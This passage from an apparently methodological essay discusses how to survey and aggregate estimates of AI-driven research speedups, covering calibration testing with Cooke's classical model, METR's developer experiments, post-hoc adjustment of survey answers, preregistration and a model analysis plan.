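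The spread of the answers is different from the uncertainty in their average. The 95% interval for the geometric mean of those seven answers runs from 1.0x to 3.8x. Surveying more people like these respondents would narrow this interval, but the quartiles would stay about where they are because people would still disagree.

Panelists who answer the four-step question also give their own ranges, which are easy to combine badly. The IDEA guide's method is to average the panelists' lowest values and, separately, their highest values. Suppose one panelist gives a range of 1.1x to 1.3x and another gives 3x to 5x. The geometric means of the ends are 1.8x and 2.5x, so the combined range contains only values that both panelists consider unrealistic. Hemming and colleagues recommend averaging the ends because it is quick and easy to explain, but acknowledge that it performed poorly against a method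 called *linear pooling* in comparisons across 73 expert studies.

In linear pooling, the analyst draws each panelist's beliefs as a curve that is highest where they think the true value most likely lies, and then averages the heights of the curves:

f(x) = (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x)) / n

Here x is a possible value of the multiplier, f₁ to fₙ are the panelists' curves, and f is the combined curve. For the two panelists above, f has one peak near 1.2x and another near 4x, so readers can see that the panel is split. Multiplying the curves instead of adding them would bring back the original problem, because it can put most of the probability in the gap between the experts, as Williams and colleagues warn. The four-step question doesn't fully determine each curve, so the analyst has to choose a shape and should publish that choice with the result.

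## Testing whether respondents are calibrated

Even a clear question put to well-chosen people can produce the wrong number, because people misjudge how much AI helps them. Respondents are *calibrated* if their estimates agree with what turns out to be true. For example, if they give ranges they are 90% sure of, about nine in ten of those ranges should contain the true value. Nobody can check a whole company's multiplier directly, but experimenters have checked people's beliefs about smaller pieces of work. Survey designers can also test respondents on questions whose answers can be checked.

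### METR's experiment with 16 developers

The best direct test is an early 2025 METR experiment by Becker and colleagues, in which AI slowed down developers who believed it had sped them up. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use it. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and offered them up to $50 or $100 for accuracy.

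| | Change in time with AI | Multiplier | Belief divided by fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32x | 1.57 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 1.25x | 1.49 |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64x | 1.95 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61x | 1.92 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84x | |

A 19% rise in time is a speed multiplier of 1/1.19, or 0.84x, so the multiplier the developers estimated afterwards was about 1.5 times the measured one. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, which puts that ratio between about 1.3 and 1.7.

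Experience hardly corrected the developers' error. After they had each finished an average of eight or nine tasks with AI, their estimate had moved only from 24% to 20%. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking output. Some found this less tiring, which may be why working with AI felt faster. The outside experts were further off than the developers, even though they had money at stake and a detailed description of the study.

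### Why 1.5 is not a correction factor

One experiment with an average speedup near 1x cannot show how to correct survey answers that report large speedups. The developers' error can be expressed as a factor of 1.5 or as 39 percentage points of working time, and it is equally reasonable to correct for either. Dividing Anthropic's 4x for Claude Mythos Preview by 1.5 gives about 2.7x. Subtracting 39 percentage points from the 75% time saving that 4x implies leaves 36%, or a speedup of only 1.56x.

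The tools have also improved. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and few people in 2026 work with AI models that weak. Kwa applied several economic models to Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026 and estimated a gain from coding agents above 2x with each one. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which may overstate the gain. If he is even roughly right, subtracting 39 points is too large a correction for Anthropic's staff.

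The tasks and the people matter too. The developers in METR's study knew their projects well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR found moderate evidence that AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. This result may not apply to a researcher who writes a new analysis script every week.

In at least one experiment, people instead underestimated the speedup from AI. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports a trial of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in which programmers had to build a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster, while participants estimated the gain at about 35% on average, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). If both percentages are cuts in time, participants estimated a 1.54x speedup when the measured speedup was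 2.27x, so they were again off by a factor of 1.5. The interval around the measured gain runs from 21% to 89%, so the size of this error is uncertain as well.

Newer reviews do not supply a better factor, because they mostly compare beliefs from some studies with measurements from others. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) finds that studies of perceived productivity are more positive than studies with objective measures. *Vibe Coding* (2026) finds a gap of about 70 percentage points between the highest claims, from users and vendors, and the lowest independent measurements. Part of that gap is error, and part is a difference in what the studies measured. The same review also lists a case where the measured gain was larger than the reported one. Anthropic's staff reported a 50% gain in 2025, while the number of code changes they merged per day rose by 67%. Merged changes are a crude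 measure of output, so this doesn't prove that the staff underestimated their gain.

### The follow-up that developers did not want to join

METR tried to update its result with a second experiment, begun in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, a multiplier of 1.22x (interval 0.92x to 1.61x). The new developers' multiplier was 1.04x (interval 0.92x to 1.18x).

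METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers did not take part at all, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 2 hours without AI. AI saves no time on seven of them and speeds up the other three by a factor of five. All ten take 20 hours without AI and 15.2 hours with it, a speedup of 1.32x. If the developer leaves the three tasks where AI helps out of the experiment, it measures no speedup.

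Some developers also left tasks unfinished if those tasks had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others could not say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR believes AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say by how much. So nobody knows whether the gap between how much developers think AI speeds them up and how much it actually does has grown or shrunk since early 2025.

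METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks that participants do not choose. Until such a trial also records its participants' beliefs, survey designers have to test their respondents' calibration directly.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to do this comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke, who calls it the *classical model*. Besides the questions the organizer cares about, respondents answer *seed questions*, whose answers the organizer knows or will soon know. For every question they give three numbers:

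- a low value, which they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below
- a median, which the truth is equally likely to fall above or below
- a high value, which they think the truth has a 95% chance of falling below

These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. With ten seed questions, a calibrated person should expect the truth to fall below the low value 0.5 times, between the low value and the median 4.5 times, between the median and the high value 4.5 times, and above the high value 0.5 times. The analyst compares these expected counts (e) with the observed counts (o):

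statistic = 2 × Σ o × ln(o / e)

Suppose the truth falls in the four intervals 3, 3, 2 and 2 times.

| Interval | Expected | Observed | o × ln(o / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 0.5 | 3 | 5.38 |
| Low value to median | 4.5 | 3 | −1.22 |
| Median to high value | 4.5 | 2 | −1.62 |
| Above the high value | 0.5 | 2 | 2.77 |

The last column adds up to 5.31, so the statistic is about 10.6. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst looks it up in a standard table of the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, and here it is about 0.014. Bad luck is unlikely to explain why this person's 90% ranges missed the truth five times out of ten.

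Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn against reading much into small differences between scores. With ten questions, the best possible counts (1, 4, 4 and 1) score only 0.83, and counts of 1, 6, 2 and 1 score 0.39, though a respondent with either result is well calibrated. The chi-square table is also only approximate for so few questions. It gives 0.014 for the example, while the exact probability is about 0.010. Hanea and Nane suggest treating 0.05 as a rough pass mark.

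Most experts fail the calibration test. Of 322 experts in professional studies from before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05. Only about 7% of combinations of experts scored that low.

A respondent could pass by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an *information score*, which rewards people for committing themselves. For each question, the analyst takes the whole span of the panel's answers and the truth, and adds 10% at each end. Then:

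information = 0.05 × ln(0.05 / r₁) + 0.45 × ln(0.45 / r₂) + 0.45 × ln(0.45 / r₃) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / r₄)

The person's four intervals cover shares r₁ to r₄ of that span. If the span is 0 to 100 hours, someone who answers 30, 50 and 70 hours scores 0.55, and someone who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The person's overall score is the average over the seed questions.

Each respondent's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, and anyone below a chosen cutoff gets no weight. Suppose the cutoff is 0.05 and three panelists have these scores:

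| Panelist | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 62.5% |
| B | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 37.5% |
| C | 0.014 | 2.0 | 0.028 | 0% |

Panelist C is the most precise but receives no weight because of the cutoff. Even without the cutoff, C would receive only about 3% of the weight, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. The analyst then uses the weights to average the panelists' probability curves, as in linear pooling.

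The calibration score can miss overestimation, which is the error that the designer of a survey about AI is worried about. For example, someone whose median is too high on nine questions out of ten, with counts of 1, 8, 1 and 0, gets a score of 0.055 and passes. The designer should therefore also divide each median by the true value and take the geometric mean of the ratios. A result near 1 means that the errors cancel out, and 1.5 means that the person's medians are typically 50% above the true values.

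### Whether the weights improve the answer

Performance weights are calculated from the seed questions, so they will naturally look good on those same questions. Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* examined 33 professional studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015. Performance weights beat equal weights on the original seed questions in all but one study.

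A fairer test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to evaluate them. When Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting still scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. Its calibration was somewhat worse, but it scored higher overall because its ranges were much narrower.

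Researchers have argued for years about tests that hold back some seed questions and weight experts by their answers to the rest. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke 2013) discusses several earlier attempts. Part of the difficulty is that a study with ten seed questions needs all of them. If the analyst holds back a question that an expert did badly on, the expert looks better on the remaining nine and so gets more weight on the question they got wrong. If the analyst holds back half of the questions, only five are left to tell good experts from bad ones.

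Critics also doubt that performance weighting is worth the effort when the aim is a single best estimate. Hanea and Nane, who favor the method, accept that equal weights often do well for that purpose and say the advantage of performance weights is in describing uncertainty. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) are more optimistic. They report that pooling the experts' full distributions with performance weights and taking the median of the result improved accuracy by 58% compared with averaging the experts' medians. Pooling with equal weights improved it by 29%, so half of the benefit was available without any seed questions.

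In practice, the cutoff can also make the result depend on very few people. In one study of ice sheets, the best-scoring combination gave weight to only two experts. Hanea and Nane reply that the others still matter, because their answers help set the range of possible values and often duplicate what the weighted experts know. That defense is fair for ice sheets, but a company that publishes a multiplier based on two employees' answers will have a harder time persuading outsiders, especially if those two gave unusually low or high answers.

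For a company's multiplier, weighting panelists equally is the better default, with the performance-weighted estimate reported alongside. The choice hardly matters if the two estimates are close, but a large gap shows that the better-calibrated panelists disagree with the rest.

### Seed questions for AI research

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that ask for predictions in the same subject as the main question. Questions about the past in a neighboring subject are a last resort. Respondents should have to reason about an uncertain quantity, as they do for the main question, instead of trying to remember a fact. These would suit an AI company:

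| Seed question | When the answer arrives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How many hours will your next task take you? | Days | Knowledge of one's own work |
| How long will your team's next ten experiments wait for chips, on average? | Weeks | Knowledge of what holds research up |
| What will the next model score on a benchmark your team uses? | Weeks or months | Expectations about AI progress |
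| In our trial, how many times as long will tasks take people without AI as with it? | A month or two | Beliefs about AI's effect on speed |

Questions that test calibration have to be ones that can be scored soon. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, some with horizons of more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had a clear answer. That wait is tolerable for a research project but too long for a survey that a company wants to finish within the quarter.

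Benchmark scores can also be noisy. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on hard programming problems, far above the median expert's forecast, but a reader commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's post that this meant 5 problems out of 15. Solving one more or one fewer would have moved the score by almost seven percentage points.

The question about an internal trial is the most relevant and the most expensive. The trial could take 40 real tasks from volunteers and randomly assign which ones they do with AI. To limit the problem that spoiled METR's second experiment, the organizer should choose the tasks, keep them short and count the hours as normal work. The result would still be imprecise. If the 40 tasks vary as much as the 246 in METR's first experiment, the interval would run from about two thirds of the measured multiplier to one and a half times it. The organizer should therefore tell respondents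 the size of the trial and ask them to predict its *measured* result. Otherwise a person who is right about AI's effect could fail the calibration test because of random error in the trial.

A company whose staff refuse to work without AI can compare two models instead, as METR did in its pilot with a fixed research task. Panelists can guess beforehand how many hours people with the newer model will need to match the older model's result.

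Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, and Hanea and Nane want at least 15. That is feasible for a panel of 15 people who have agreed to give up some hours, but too much for a staff survey, where the designer can test the group instead of each person. If 130 people each give a 90% range for their own next task, and they are well calibrated as a group, the truth should fall inside about 117 of the ranges. If it falls inside only 80, the group is overconfident. Asking about 130 different tasks is better than asking everyone about the same one, because a single surprise on a shared task would make all 130 people wrong together.

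### Whether the skill carries over

For AI multipliers, there are good reasons to doubt the classical model's assumption that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the main question.

In METR's first experiment, developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they got the direction of AI's effect wrong. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Someone who always guesses half the true time has a perfect correlation of 1, so correlation does not detect an error that runs through every forecast. Errors in duration forecasts also may not matter for the multiplier, because a person who guesses half the true time both with AI and without it still gets the ratio right.

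Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one type of task transfers to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between those quantities.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives similar evidence from a 2022 tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics answered 172 questions. Once the outcomes of 38 questions were known, the institute compared people's accuracy on them with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. Good short-term forecasters held views across the whole range, so the institute could not use short-term accuracy to tell who was right about the long term.

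That leaves the internal trial as the only seed question in the table that tests the relevant belief, and even it covers only speed on chosen tasks. Predicting the trial well shows that someone knows how much AI helps with those tasks, but not that they can judge the value of their month's work or imagine the company after six months without AI. A bad prediction is more informative. If the panel expects 3x and the trial finds 1.5x, there is little reason to trust the panel's answer to a harder question about the same thing.

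### The record of AI experts

The 2022 tournament also shows how well AI experts predict their own field. Three questions were about how well AI would do on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

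| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were also surprised, though less often than the superforecasters. Even so, across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than members of the public. But the typical individual did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

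Survey designers can make the same comparison between respondents and a mechanical rule. For a question about how long a person's next task will take, the rule could be to use the average length of their last five tasks. If respondents can't beat the rule, their scores reflect consistent task lengths more than good judgment.

In their 2025 pilot on the acceleration of AI research, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute gave participants unrelated general-knowledge questions and compared the forecasts of those who did well on them with the forecasts of those who did badly. Such questions are easy to write and have immediate answers, but under Hanea and Nane's scheme they are further from the subject than any seed question should be. They can show little beyond which participants give ranges that are too narrow.

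### What training can fix

People can learn to give better ranges. In experiments published in 1980, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff trained people over 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments each, with detailed feedback. They improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The gains carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

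One practice session provides most of the benefit of calibration training. Hanea and Nane recommend asking practice questions before the real ones. Some organizers take these from the panel's own field, while others use topics such as the weather so that people concentrate on how to express uncertainty. A company could give panelists ten practice questions, show them how often their 90% ranges contained the truth, and then give them ten more.

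This kind of practice teaches people to widen their ranges, but it does little to correct a bias in one direction. A panelist who used to answer "3x to 5x" may learn to answer "2x to 7x", which hardly moves the middle of the range. If the true speedup is 1.5x, both ranges are too high.

Feedback on the internal trial might shift the middle of the panel's answers. A panelist who predicted 3x and learns that the trial found 1.5x has a reason to reconsider their answer about the whole company. But panelists may overcorrect, which is one possible explanation for the low answers that METR's own staff gave in its survey. The organizer should therefore ask the main question before and after the panel sees the trial's result, and publish both sets of answers.

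## Fixing the analysis in advance and adjusting answers afterwards

Organizers who think respondents overestimate AI's help can also lower the answers after collecting them. The AI Futures Project appears to have done this. The median answer to its late 2024 survey was a speedup of about 1.2x, but its *AI 2027* website gave 1.05x for December 2024.

### From 1.2x to 1.05x

The reader who had questioned the group's baseline also asked how the group got from one number to the other, and whether it had fixed the correction in advance. The forecaster was not sure of the exact process, but the group had probably estimated the website's numbers mostly independently, with the survey in mind as a rough check. The numbers were best guesses that nobody had spent much time on.

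The forecaster still thought the two numbers were about consistent, for these reasons:

- The form and the website used different baseline years.
- Researchers probably underestimate how much smaller a speedup of progress is than a speedup of labor, especially on a form, where nobody talks it through with them. Judging by their other answers, at least two respondents did not understand the difference.
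- The group also gave weight to its own views, because it had thought about the question more than the respondents had. The forecaster granted that the respondents had the advantage of doing frontier research.

Confusion between labor and progress can explain only part of the gap. Suppose all five respondents mistakenly reported a labor speedup. The analyst would convert each answer to a speedup in algorithmic progress, the subject of the question, by raising it to the power of labor's elasticity. At Greenblatt's central value of 0.55, the median falls from 1.2x to 1.11x. It falls to 1.06x only at 0.3, the lowest value he finds somewhat plausible. The forecaster also guessed that the choice of baseline year made little difference to the answers. The group's own views therefore probably account for a good part of the gap.

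When forecasters adjust survey answers using their own views, the result is their own estimate, not a correction of the survey. They may have good reasons to trust their judgment over that of five busy researchers. But readers who see 1.2x and 1.05x side by side can't tell whether the figures are two separate opinions or whether one was made by adjusting the other.

The reader accepted the explanation but worried that cutting a 20% speedup to 5%, especially after the survey, might hide an important signal. The website's own forecast was 1.13x for April 2025 and 1.21x for August 2025, so a survey result of 1.2x, taken at face value, put AI research eight or nine months ahead of that forecast. METR's experiment a few months later found that AI was slowing experienced developers down, so the lower number may well have been closer to the truth. But an organizer who expects 1.05x and lowers any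 higher result to match can't learn from a survey that the expectation was too low.

### How large the cut was

The two also disagreed about how to describe the cut. The reader saw the gain fall from 20% to 5%, a reduction of 75%, and would have guessed at no more than 50%. The forecaster replied that the right comparison was the power to which 1.05 must be raised to give 1.2:

n = ln(1.2) / ln(1.05) ≈ 3.7

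The two descriptions give almost the same result for a speedup of 1.2. In the first, a quarter of the gain remains, which leaves 1.05. In the second, the analyst raises 1.2 to the power of 1/3.7, or 0.27, which also gives about 1.05. The results differ noticeably only for large speedups, as the table shows. The table also includes division, which is the method for changing a baseline.

| Rule | 1.2x becomes | 4x becomes | When it is right |
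|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by 1.14 | 1.05x | 3.5x | The answers include help from older AI that belongs in the baseline |
| Keep a quarter of the gain | 1.05x | 1.75x | People report four times the gain they really get |
| Raise to the power of 0.27 | 1.05x | 1.45x | People reported labor when asked about progress, and the elasticity is 0.27 |

The forecaster's description fits the mistake the group suspected, because progress depends on labor raised to a power. But as the reader pointed out, it applies only if respondents hadn't already converted their answers from labor to progress. If someone believes AI doubles labor and correctly answers 1.46x for progress, an analyst who converts that answer again would reduce it to 1.23x.

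The percentage better describes what the cut means for a forecast. At 1.2x, a company makes 14.4 months' worth of progress in a year, and at 1.05x it makes 12.6. The extra progress falls from 2.4 months to 0.6, a drop of 75%.

All three rules turn 1.2x into 1.05x, so an organizer who tested them only on the AI Futures survey could not choose between them. If the next survey gave 4x, the organizer could report anything from 1.45x to 3.5x, depending on the rule. A plan that only promises to "adjust for overestimation" therefore does little to limit what the organizer can report.

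### Following up with only some respondents

Organizers can also change a result by asking certain respondents to reconsider, as Anthropic did with five of its staff. Two had said that Claude Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher, and three had said this was likely within three months. After the follow-up, Anthropic reported a count of zero.

Anthropic had good reason to check some of those answers, but it contacted none of the eleven people who had said a replacement was unlikely. Suppose a company surveys 160 people, of whom 40 really believe that the model could replace a researcher and 120 do not. Suppose also that a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box.

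| | Say yes | Say no |
|---|---|---|
| Really believe it (40) | 30 | 10 |
| Do not believe it (120) | 30 | 90 |
| Total | 60 | 100 |

The first count is 60, which is too high. If the company talks to everyone who said yes, without any pressure, 30 people correct their mistake and the count falls to 30, which is too low because nobody has spoken to the ten believers who ticked "no". If the company instead talks to a random half of each group, it finds 15 mistakes among 30 people who said yes and 5 among 50 who said no. Doubling these gives estimates of 30 and 10 mistakes in the full groups, so the corrected count is 60 − 30 + 10 = 40, which is right.

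Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem in its checks on early claims about Claude Mythos Preview's research contributions. It said its focus on positive claims "provides some selection bias", and nobody had searched for contributions that staff had overlooked.

The count of zero also treated one person as a no, though that person never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) rated this a significant issue in its original review. According to METR, an accurate summary would have said that one person did not directly answer and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR dropped the point from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

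Anthropic may not have needed a count of zero. It set no threshold in advance for this survey, though it broadly expected a model capable of replacing such researchers to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all of its internal domains. Five positive answers out of 16 might not have met that description. If Anthropic had decided beforehand how many positive answers would matter, it could have published the five unchanged and explained its doubts about them. To its credit, it did publish the original counts, which is how outsiders know about the change.

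### Excluding answers by a rule

In its 2026 survey, METR instead gave each of the 359 respondents points for signs of careless answering and removed the 10 who had more than five points.

| Sign | Points |
|---|---|
| The same share of work time for every activity | 2 |
| More experience with AI agents than with AI tools in general | 3 |
| Work time that adds up to 150% or more | 1, or 2 from 300% |
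| One answer says that AI helps and another that it hurts | 3, or 6 if both are pronounced |
| The months and copies answers differ at least threefold | 1, or 2 from tenfold |
| Would need at least five times their salary to give up AI | 1, or 2 from twenty times |

The rule mostly penalizes contradictions rather than high or low answers, though it also gives points for a reported gain that fell from one year to the next. Someone whose answers imply 0.6x on one question and 1.67x on another gets six points and is excluded, while someone who reports 20x on every question gets no points for that. The rule is therefore less likely than a one-sided follow-up to push the result the way an organizer hopes.

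METR does not say whether it chose the points and the cutoff before it saw the answers. It did try other cutoffs, and most of its main results hardly changed, though the median for speed did. With very tight cutoffs, the forecast for March 2027 also rose somewhat.

Removing 10 of 359 people can move the median by at most five places in the ranked answers. If all ten had given the highest answers, it would move from the 180th-lowest answer to the 175th. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, even that small shift could change the median from 3x to 2.5x. Testing several cutoffs shows whether this happens, but not whether the organizer would have picked a different list of signs if the results had looked different.

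### Why a plan has to come first

*Preregistration* means publishing or time-stamping the questions, the sample and the analysis before seeing the answers. Psychologists adopted it widely after *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed how easily researchers can fool themselves without it. The paper simulated experiments with no real effect, 5% of which should have found one by chance under the usual standard. The simulated researchers could choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a first look at the data, control for gender or not, and drop one of three experimental conditions. No single freedom raised the false-positive rate above 13%, but all four together raised it to about 60%. *False-Positive Psychology* warned that even this might be an underestimate because real researchers may take more liberties, as *False False Positive Psychology*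 (2021) recounts.

Choosing an analysis after seeing the answers can bias the result even if nobody cheats. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that a researcher who runs only one analysis can still have this problem, if different data would have led to a different analysis. For example, an organizer who sees one answer of 8x among answers near 1.5x may delete it as an obvious mistake, but would have kept it if the other answers had been near 5x.

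Surveys of AI speedups leave a lot of room for such choices. With the seven answers used earlier to compare averages, which ran from 1.1x to 8x, the analyst can keep or drop the highest, use any of the four averages, and convert the result to overall progress with an elasticity of 0.3, 0.55 or 0.7. That makes 24 possible results, from 1.07x to 1.63x. There is a reasonable argument for each choice, and an analyst who already believes that AI matters little, or a lot, will find some of those arguments more persuasive.

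In *The Preregistration Revolution* (2018), the psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues explain that preregistration is meant to keep predictions separate from explanations that researchers find after seeing the data. Researchers may still explore the data, but they can't test an idea on the same data it came from. A company that surveys its staff may therefore look for teams with unusually high gains, as long as it labels the finding as exploratory and tests it in the next round.

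A vague plan gives little protection against fitting the analysis to the results. The AI Futures forecaster used the word "pre-register" for a plan to give frontier researchers' answers by far the most weight in any rerun of the survey. This is better than choosing the weights afterwards, but it leaves their size open, since "by far the most" could mean three times the weight of other answers or fifty times.

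Preregistration also can't improve a bad question. A company that doesn't want to reveal its plan before a survey can give the plan to an outside reviewer or publish a hash of the document, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. The company should also tell the reviewer about every survey it starts, because otherwise it could run three and publish only the one whose results it liked.

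### When to adjust anyway

Organizers have a good reason to adjust answers afterwards. If two of five respondents answered a question about labor when the survey asked about progress, publishing the unadjusted median of all five means publishing a known error. Nobody can anticipate every misunderstanding, so a plan that forbids all corrections will sometimes force the organizer to report a number that no informed person believes.

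Evidence from business forecasting gives this some support. In 2009, Robert Fildes and colleagues published a study of more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where planners adjusted computer-generated forecasts. In three of the four companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests the planners were optimistic.

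By that standard, the cut from 1.2x to 1.05x looks respectable because it was large, downward and made for a specific reason. But sales planners soon find out how much the company sold, so they can learn which adjustments work, whereas nobody ever finds out the true speedup in December 2024. The study gives a reason to avoid small tweaks, but little evidence about whether forecasters can judge how much AI researchers exaggerate.

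Organizers should therefore correct misunderstandings but not adjust the result for their general doubts. If someone has misread the question, the organizer can explain it and ask again. The AI Futures forecaster suggested something similar, and would have adjusted the answers less if the form had asked people to explain how they got from labor to progress and the group had counted only those who understood that step. An organizer who suspects that staff generally exaggerate should account for that in a separate estimate under their own name.

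According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026), Anthropic left its survey result unchanged but commented that the true gain was somewhat lower than 4x, citing METR's research on how developers overestimate AI's help. This is the right form for an adjustment, but it needs more detail, because "somewhat lower" could mean 3.5x or 2x.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is more explicit. Its forecasters thought that staff at AI companies probably overestimate how much AI speeds up their coding, but reasoned that, unless this bias had grown a lot, the gain (the speedup multiplier minus one) was still doubling every 3.6 months. One forecaster used five months instead, partly in deference to two researchers who felt growth had been slower. The update gives both numbers, so readers can decide whether to defer to the same people.

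Even this reasoning depends on the kind of bias. If staff always report twice their real gain (the multiplier minus 1), the doubling time is unaffected. But if they overstate the multiplier itself by a factor of 1.5, they report true values of 1.2x and 3x as 1.8x and 4.5x. The reported gain then grows a bit more than fourfold, from 0.8 to 3.5, while the real gain grows tenfold, from 0.2 to 2.

### A model plan

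The plan below is for a company that asks a panel to estimate the company's serial labor multiplier and asks its technical staff to estimate the value of their own work. The plan should be short enough that people read it.

| Item | What the plan says |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The main result is the company's serial labor multiplier, from the panel. The staff's answers to the months question are a separate result. We will not combine them. |
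| Baseline | Six months without chatbots, coding assistants or AI agents, with the same staff, computing power and AI inside model training. |
| Sample | The panel is the 15 people on the attached list. The staff survey goes to everyone on the technical staff on March 1 and closes on March 21. |
| Exclusions | We exclude blank, zero and negative answers. We exclude nobody for a high or low number. We report staff results with and without people who failed the comprehension check. |
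| Summary | Geometric mean and median for the panel, median for the staff, with quartiles for both. |
| Conversion | Overall progress = 2/3 × L^a + 1/3, where L is the panel's geometric mean and a is 0.3, 0.55 and 0.7. We publish all three results. |
| Correction | Two people who see each panelist's reasons, but not the number, decide whether the panelist answered the right question. If not, we explain it and the panelist answers again. We make no other changes. |
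| Follow-up | We talk to every panelist and to 20 randomly chosen staff respondents, using the same script for all. |
| Meaning | Below 3.7x, the panel's answer implies that AI has not doubled overall progress. Above 21x, it implies that it has. In between, the survey does not decide. |

Hiding panelists' numbers from the people who judge their reasons matters most when an answer is extreme. Judges who know that a panelist said 8x will look harder for a misunderstanding than if the panelist had said 1.5x.

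The two limits in the last row come from elasticities of 0.7 and 0.3. The gap between the limits is wide, and a result of 4x would fall inside it. A company that finds this out beforehand can try to narrow the range of elasticities or decide to rely on other evidence.

Before sending out the survey, the analyst should run the whole analysis on made-up answers. This usually exposes gaps in the plan, such as having no rule for an answer like "2–3". If the company still has to depart from the plan once real answers arrive, it should say what it changed and when, and also publish the result the original plan would have given.

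### What to publish

When Anthropic reported the 4x figure for Claude Mythos Preview, Ryan Greenblatt complained that the public knew almost nothing about the survey behind it. Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt asked Anthropic to include the following in future reports:

- the exact question, and how long people spent on it
- whether the company considers the survey low-effort or not very meaningful
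- whether the answers mostly capture a general impression that would not change much with the wording
- the company's own view of the speedup, and that of key individuals such as its co-founder Jared Kaplan, for a precisely defined quantity
- the reasons for that view, even if they are hard to put into words or partly redacted

Greenblatt also thought it would be reasonable for a company to leave such a survey out of a report if it doesn't consider the survey very informative. That seems better than publishing a startling number with a vague endorsement. About two months later, Anthropic published some of the missing details, namely the number of respondents, the median and the comparison it had used.

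Publishing how long respondents took is useful because quick answers may be too high. METR thinks its respondents might have given lower numbers if they had thought for longer. A web form can record the time automatically, and the organizer can compare the answers of the fastest third of respondents with those of the slowest third.

Survey reports should give the response rate both overall and by group. Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups in their survey of AI researchers and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. A company can use its staff list to compare response rates by team and by how much people use AI.

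Survey reports should show any adjusted number next to the raw one, with each adjustment on its own line. The table below shows how this might have looked for the AI Futures survey. The sizes of the adjustments are assumptions, because the group did not record its own.

| Step | Speedup | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the answers | 1.20x | None |
| Convert from labor to progress | 1.11x | All five respondents reported labor, and the elasticity is 0.55 |
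| Move the baseline from 2022 to 2023 | 1.06x | 2023's AI gave a speedup of 1.04x |
| Add the organizers' own view | 1.05x | The organizers know better than the respondents |

Readers who think only some respondents were confused can redo the second line, and those who trust frontier researchers more than forecasters can stop at the third line.

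## Checking the estimate against other evidence

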